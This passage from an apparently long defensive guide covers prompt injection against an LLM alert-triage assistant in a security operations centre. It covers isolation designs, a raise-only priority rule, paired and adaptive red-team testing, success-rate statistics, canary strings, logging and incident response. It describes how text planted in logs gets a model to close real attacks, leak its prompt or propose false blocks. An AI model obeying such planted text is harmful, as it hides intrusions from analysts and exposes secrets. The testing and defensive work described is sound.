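| Reading the entry | One model has the text, the whole system prompt and the tools | The reader has the text and the triage rules, but no tools |
| Searching for more | The model writes the next search, so the text can influence it | Code runs a fixed search for the address the server recorded |
| Copying the prompt | The free-text reason can contain it | The reader can return only a verdict and a reason from a list |
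| Proposing a block | The model can name the payment company's address | Code can propose only the recorded address, and rejects any on a protected list |
| Verdict | "Close" | "Close" |
| Outcome | The prompt is in the ticket, a false block awaits approval, and the alert is closed | The alert is closed |

The rebuilt design prevents two of the three harms without relying on the model. But it loses some of Heron's ability to investigate, because the original design could use each result to choose the next search. FIDES, another dual-model system, is a possible compromise. According to Foerster and colleagues, its planner can choose one action at a time but can't see the contents of tool outputs.

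The choice of model to read the untrusted data also matters. Willison notes that a CaMeL system could use a small local model for this, which would keep private data away from the company hosting the planner. CaMeL's designers reason that extracting data is easier than planning. In triage, though, the plan is only seven lines long and reading the evidence is the hard part, so a SOC that chose a weak model to read it to save money would make the remaining attack easier.

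### A valid answer can still be false

The rebuilt Heron accepts "close" because it's one of the two permitted answers. Code can check that the answer is permitted, but not that the alert is harmless. Many of Pandey and Bhujang's fixed labels were also valid but wrong.

A stricter policy doesn't help much. If the policy checks only the arguments of close_alert, it allows the call, because the alert's number comes from the SIEM and not from untrusted log text. If it also considers what led to the call, it must block every closure, because every verdict depends on that text. CaMeLoT's rule that the agent must resolve or escalate each ticket has a similar gap, since the agent can satisfy it by wrongly resolving a ticket.

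*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent misleading summaries. It also describes tasks in which untrusted content has to drive a consequential action, such as adding a meeting requested by email to a calendar. Existing systems ask the user to confirm these actions. The paper describes identifying which of these tasks can be secured as the deepest open problem in the area.

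Alert triage belongs to this group. Heron's verdict is useful only if it depends on the log entry, and the stranger wrote part of that entry. Isolation can keep the stranger's text away from secrets, tools and other alerts, but Heron has to read that text to reach a verdict. The engineers can still decide what the verdict is allowed to change.

### Letting the model raise an alert but never lower it

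One option is to let Heron make an alert more urgent but never less urgent. The SIEM's detection rule assigns the first priority, the model suggests another, and code keeps the higher of the two:

final priority = max(SIEM priority, model's priority)

Heron also loses the right to close alerts. Planted text that gets a verdict of "harmless" then has no effect on the alert's priority.

This is close to the rule David C cites, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it's reading. A stranger can already get the SOC's attention with a conspicuous attack, so letting the stranger's text raise an alert's priority gives them little new power, but letting it close an alert gives them a power that only the SOC should have. Pandey and Bhujang recommend a similar but less strict rule, under which a model could recommend doing nothing only if the evidence is explicit and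 software can check it.

As an illustration, suppose Heron receives 1,000 alerts, 50 malicious and 950 benign. Automatic closure removes 70% of the benign alerts, and planted text gets 20% of the malicious ones closed. Assume Heron makes no other mistakes about malicious alerts.

| | Heron may close alerts | Heron may only raise them |
|---|---|---|
| Benign alerts closed | 665 | 0 |
| Malicious alerts closed | 10 | 0 |
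| Alerts left for analysts | 325 | 1,000 |

The raise-only rule prevents 10 missed attacks but gives up 665 useful closures, so analysts have 675 more alerts to review. If each alert takes five minutes, the extra work is about 56 hours, or 5.6 hours for each attack that Heron would have hidden. Catching an attack that would have led to stolen customer data is worth the time, but catching a routine scan that the firewall would have stopped anyway is not.

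Whether the rule is worth the time also depends on how often planted text works. At a success rate of 2%, the rule would take more than 55 hours and prevent only one missed attack. A SOC with a very robust model might reasonably choose to close its less serious alerts automatically. But it would need to know the success rate for its own logs, and an attacker who had rehearsed could raise that rate.

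The calculation holds only if the analysts read every alert. Suppose they have time for only 600 of the 1,000. If they pick alerts at random, they miss about 20 of the 50 attacks, more than they would miss with automatic closure. If Heron raises the 325 alerts it would otherwise have left open, the analysts read those first and then 275 of the remaining 675. They find about four of the 10 attacks that Heron did not raise because of planted text, and miss six. If they have time for only 325 alerts, they miss all 10, and the rule is no better than automatic closure.

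Attackers can also exploit the ordering of alerts. They can't lower the priority of their own alert, but they could bury it by sending a lot of harmless traffic with text that gets Heron to raise the priority of the resulting alerts. The engineers could limit how many alerts Heron may raise for each source address, although an attacker can use many addresses. The engineers could also put the raised alerts in a separate queue, so that alerts the SIEM rated as urgent keep their place.

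The shop doesn't have to apply the rule to every closure. Some alerts come from its own scanners, and code can confirm these without using the model. If 400 of the 665 benign alerts came from the scanners, code could close them, and text planted in a log could not affect those decisions. Analysts would then spend about 23 hours reading 275 extra alerts, instead of having 675 to read.

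## How can a team test and monitor these defences?

Whether Heron should close alerts by itself depends on how often planted text succeeds against the shop's own prompt, logs and model. The published figures come from other systems, so the engineers have to measure this rate themselves. They also have to keep monitoring Heron after testing, because an attacker can try text that they didn't test.

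### Pairing each attack with a control

The engineers start with realistic alerts for which an analyst has recorded the right answer. They run each malicious alert through Heron unchanged, then again with a test injection in a field an outsider could fill. If the verdict changes from "escalate" to "close", the injection is the likely cause, because nothing else differs.

There could be other causes, though. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran paired tests on alerts from a simulated company. When every field the attacker could write contained fixed, instruction-like text, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one attack because of the text but kept open three it would otherwise have closed. Canale puts the background rate of changed verdicts at about 10%, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of any particular cause.

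The engineers should therefore count changes in both directions. If 12 of 160 pairs moved towards "close" and two towards "escalate", chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. A split of five to four would be almost no evidence of a shift.

A fuller test uses several versions of each record:

| Record | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Malicious, unchanged | Heron misses this attack without any help |
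| Malicious, with harmless text of similar length | Extra text distracts the model |
| Malicious, with a test injection | The planted instruction or claim works |
| Benign, unchanged | Heron escalates too much |
| Benign, with ordinary text that resembles an instruction | A defence overreacts to normal tickets and error messages |

The benign records matter because an assistant that escalated everything would pass every injection test. The injections should include direct overrides, false claims of authority, imitated structure, false facts and text spread over several log entries.

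The test text should also reach the model by the same route as an attacker's. An engineer can send it to a test web server and let the logging software and the SIEM process it. Pandey and Bhujang note that truncation and other changes in real logs could make an injection weaker or stronger, and pasting text straight into the model would miss this. Replacing the model with a simulation would be worse, because the correlation between their simulated analyst's results and the real model's was only 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations.

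### Scoring what the analyst receives

Heron's label, summary and recommended action need separate scores, because an injection can remove the attack from the summary while leaving the label correct, as happened in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Before the test, an analyst can list the facts that each summary must contain, such as the source address, the target and whether the attack succeeded. Missing facts, false facts and lowered severity count as failures in the summary. A missing escalation or a block on the wrong address counts as a failure in the action.

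Code can check an address or a severity level, but a person has to read at least a sample of the summaries to catch softer wording. A second language model could help read them, but the summaries might also expose that model to the planted text.

A single average success rate would hide important differences between attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent with five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate was 57%, but both the success rate and the potential harm varied widely between tasks. For Heron, a wrongly closed scan and a wrongly closed data theft shouldn't count as the same failure.

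Counting only alerts can also mislead. In Canale's tests, flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, even without any injection. Because some attacks had set off several alerts, those closures made the SOC entirely miss 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. The engineers should report both the number of alerts wrongly closed and the number of attacks missed, because nobody would investigate the missed attacks.

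A team should repeat the whole test after any change of model, prompt, parser or tool. A longer log field or a new search tool can open a new attack route even if the prompt stays the same. A hosted model may also change without an obvious announcement, so the team should also run a smaller set of tests every night. Canale built a nightly check of this kind for the detection stages. The check generates new data, compares each measure with ten reference runs, and fails if any result is more than three standard deviations worse than their average.

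### What zero failures in 160 trials proves

Suppose none of the 160 injections succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which 160 clean trials in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^160 = 0.025, so p ≈ 2.3%

The real rate may be much lower, but this test can't show that. If an attacker made n attempts and each succeeded independently at rate p, the chance of at least one success would be:

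1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 90%. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 0.1% would take almost 3,700 trials without a successful attack. Even at that rate, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had this result in LogJack, but the 160 trials were five runs of each of 32 texts. If all five runs of a text always agreed, there would effectively be only 32 trials, and the upper limit would be about 11%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that correlated attempts weaken this kind of interval. It resamples whole cases instead of single attempts, but that doesn't help here, because any sample drawn from all zeros is all zeros. Heron's engineers would learn more from writing new test records than from rerunning the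 old ones.

Canale shows that a perfect test result may not be repeated. In three simulated periods, a complete pipeline with Gemini 4 at the end missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's verdict. With only 25 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. In three new periods, the model missed four attacks.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 90% figure assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that 2.3% of alert types fool Heron every time and the rest never do. The average success rate is the same, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen alert type would have only a 2.3% chance of producing any success. An attacker who tried many types would eventually find a weak one and could then use it repeatedly.

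*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between. It treats each target's success rate as a draw from a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β determine how much targets differ. For many attempts on one target, the chance of at least one success is roughly:

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.25, the average rate is again 2.3%, but most targets have a rate close to zero. The chance of success in 100 attempts is then about 28%, not 90%.

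When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The rate would have been almost 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success.

A fixed list of attacks can greatly understate what an attacker who learns from failures can achieve. Canale had a model write an injected text, receive only the verdict, and try again. Of the 27 attacks that Flash-lite had left open without any injection, the attacking model got 22% closed at the first attempt and 56% within eight. The fixed text in the paired test had closed only one. The texts that worked gave plausible explanations for the activity, such as authorised maintenance, rather than commands. Retrying doesn't always help. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases at the first attempt and gained nothing from three more.

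CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, found an even larger gap when it tested attacks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The team measured its attacks on different tasks from the ones it used to develop them, so the 81% doesn't just reflect attacks tailored to particular tasks.

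Heron's engineers can copy this method by giving a tester an isolated copy of Heron, its full prompt and a fixed number of tries per alert, then running the successful texts on alerts the tester hasn't seen. *Cortex* counts a whole adaptive attack, with its budget, as one trial, so 20 alerts with 50 tries each make 20 trials, not 1,000. The shop can't organise a public competition like the one CAISI helped to analyse, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts, but even one outside tester may think of something the engineers didn't.

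### Canary strings

A canary is a unique, meaningless string that the engineers place in the system prompt. A program searches Heron's tickets, chat answers and outgoing requests for the string. A match shows that the part of the prompt containing the canary was copied. If each copy of the prompt has its own canary, the match also shows which copy leaked.

A canary detects a leak only when the output contains the canary string. The string wouldn't appear if Heron explained the scanner exception to the contractor in its own words, and even a word-for-word leak can omit it. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested the canary checks in two open-source detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, using 11,000 queries designed to make a document assistant leak its instructions, and concluded that the checks, as implemented, were not effective. The engineers could place several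 canaries among the instructions instead of one at the edge, but a search that finds none of them doesn't prove that the prompt is secret.

A fake credential like those in Moore's experiment can work as a canary too, and it can reveal copying outside the shop's own systems.

### Recording verdicts and reviewing closed alerts

When Heron makes a mistake, the engineers need to know exactly what the model received. For each verdict, the pipeline should record the version and hash of the prompt, the model version, the complete context, every tool call, the raw answer and the action the code took. The original log line isn't enough, because the parser may have changed it. HITRUST, which publishes a security framework for organisations, similarly requires a record of the exact input and output, the time, the account, the origin of the request and the model version. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends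 such logs partly so that a team can reconstruct an incident. The engineers can't count on reproducing the answer later. Canale found that the answers of Gemini 4 with reasoning could vary even at its most repeatable setting.

These records need strict access controls because they contain the whole system prompt, customers' data and any text that attackers planted. The pipeline's account should be able to add records but not read or delete them. Heron's searches should exclude the log, or an old injection could return to its context as part of the SOC's own history. An injection could also reach any other model that summarises the log. Reviewers' screens need the same plain-text display as Heron's tickets.

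The team can compare Heron's verdicts with conventional detections. An engineer can track how many alerts from each SIEM rule Heron closes and investigate a sudden rise. If a source address later turns up in a confirmed attack, code can reopen every alert from that address. These checks won't reveal an attack that the other tools also missed.

People should also review a random sample of closed alerts. In the illustration from the previous section, Heron closed 675 alerts, 10 of them malicious. A random sample of 50 would take about four hours to read and have a 54% chance of containing at least one of the 10. Random review is therefore better for estimating the error rate over several weeks than for catching a particular intrusion. The reviewer should judge each alert before seeing Heron's reason for closing it, which might be persuasive but wrong.

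The team can find more alerts to review by rerunning closed ones with one outsider-written field hidden. If hiding the user agent changes the verdict from "close" to "escalate", an analyst should review the alert. Rerunning all 675 would cost about $6 per hidden field, at the roughly $0.009 per call that Canale paid for Gemini 4. This check can miss an injection in the same field as the attack, because hiding the field also removes the evidence of the attack.

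### What ETSI, MITRE and NIST ask for

ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets the most specific requirements. In its standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns duties to developers and to the organisations that operate AI systems. The camping shop has both sets of duties because it built and runs Heron.

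| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Test the system before deployment | Required |
| Use independent security testers | Recommended |
| Test again after a major update, as if it were a new model | Recommended |
| Keep an audit trail that covers the operation and lifecycle of prompts | Required |
| Log changes to system prompts | Recommended |
| Log system and user actions | Required |
| Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour | Recommended |
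| Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Required |

The standard doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable attack success rate, so a team could meet the testing requirement with a weak test. The team still has to choose both values itself.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the engineers can use to look for gaps in their test plan. It covers evasion of AI-based security software and describes how attackers prepare using substitute models, sometimes offline, where the defender can't easily interfere. Its countermeasures include logging a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps and tool use.

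NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which covers both securing AI systems and using AI for defence, is less settled. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST was still discussing its usability with the community in spring 2026. CAISI's advice to adapt the attacks, repeat them and report each task separately is more directly useful for a test plan.

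### Responding to an incident

ETSI requires an incident plan but leaves the steps to the organisation. Heron needs separate procedures for a leaked prompt, an altered prompt and a manipulated verdict:

| Step | Leaked prompt | Altered prompt | Manipulated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Cancel any credential in the prompt and suspend the account or route that leaked it | Stop automatic closures and load the last approved version | Reopen the alert and stop automatic closures of that type |
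| Preserve | Save the queries, the answers and the place where the canary appeared | Save the altered text, its hash and the edit records | Save the original log entry, the full context and the answer |
| Find the extent | List the rules that the reader learned and the alerts those rules closed | Find every verdict with the altered prompt's hash | Search other contexts, tickets and saved notes for similar text |
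| Repair | Narrow the exposed exceptions or move them into code | Remove the editor's access and fix the flaw that allowed the edit | Reduce what the verdict can trigger and correct the handling of the field |
| Test again | Give the tester the leaked prompt | Run the full test on the restored prompt | Add the planted text and new variations to the test set |

When an analyst finds a wrongly closed alert, the engineer should first compare the prompt hash recorded with the verdict to the approved hash. If they differ, the team follows the procedure for an altered prompt. If they match, the engineer reruns the alert several times with and without the suspicious text. A consistent difference in the verdicts points to manipulation, while the same wrong verdict with and without the text suggests a bad rule or an ordinary mistake by the model.

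More than one procedure may apply, because someone who has read the prompt could use it to write a better injection. The team should therefore check recent closures after a leak. Restoring the old prompt would not help with a manipulated verdict, because the stranger never changed the prompt and could send the same text again. During the investigation, the engineers should keep the planted text in restricted storage and put only a reference to it in the ticket, because Heron may read the ticket later.
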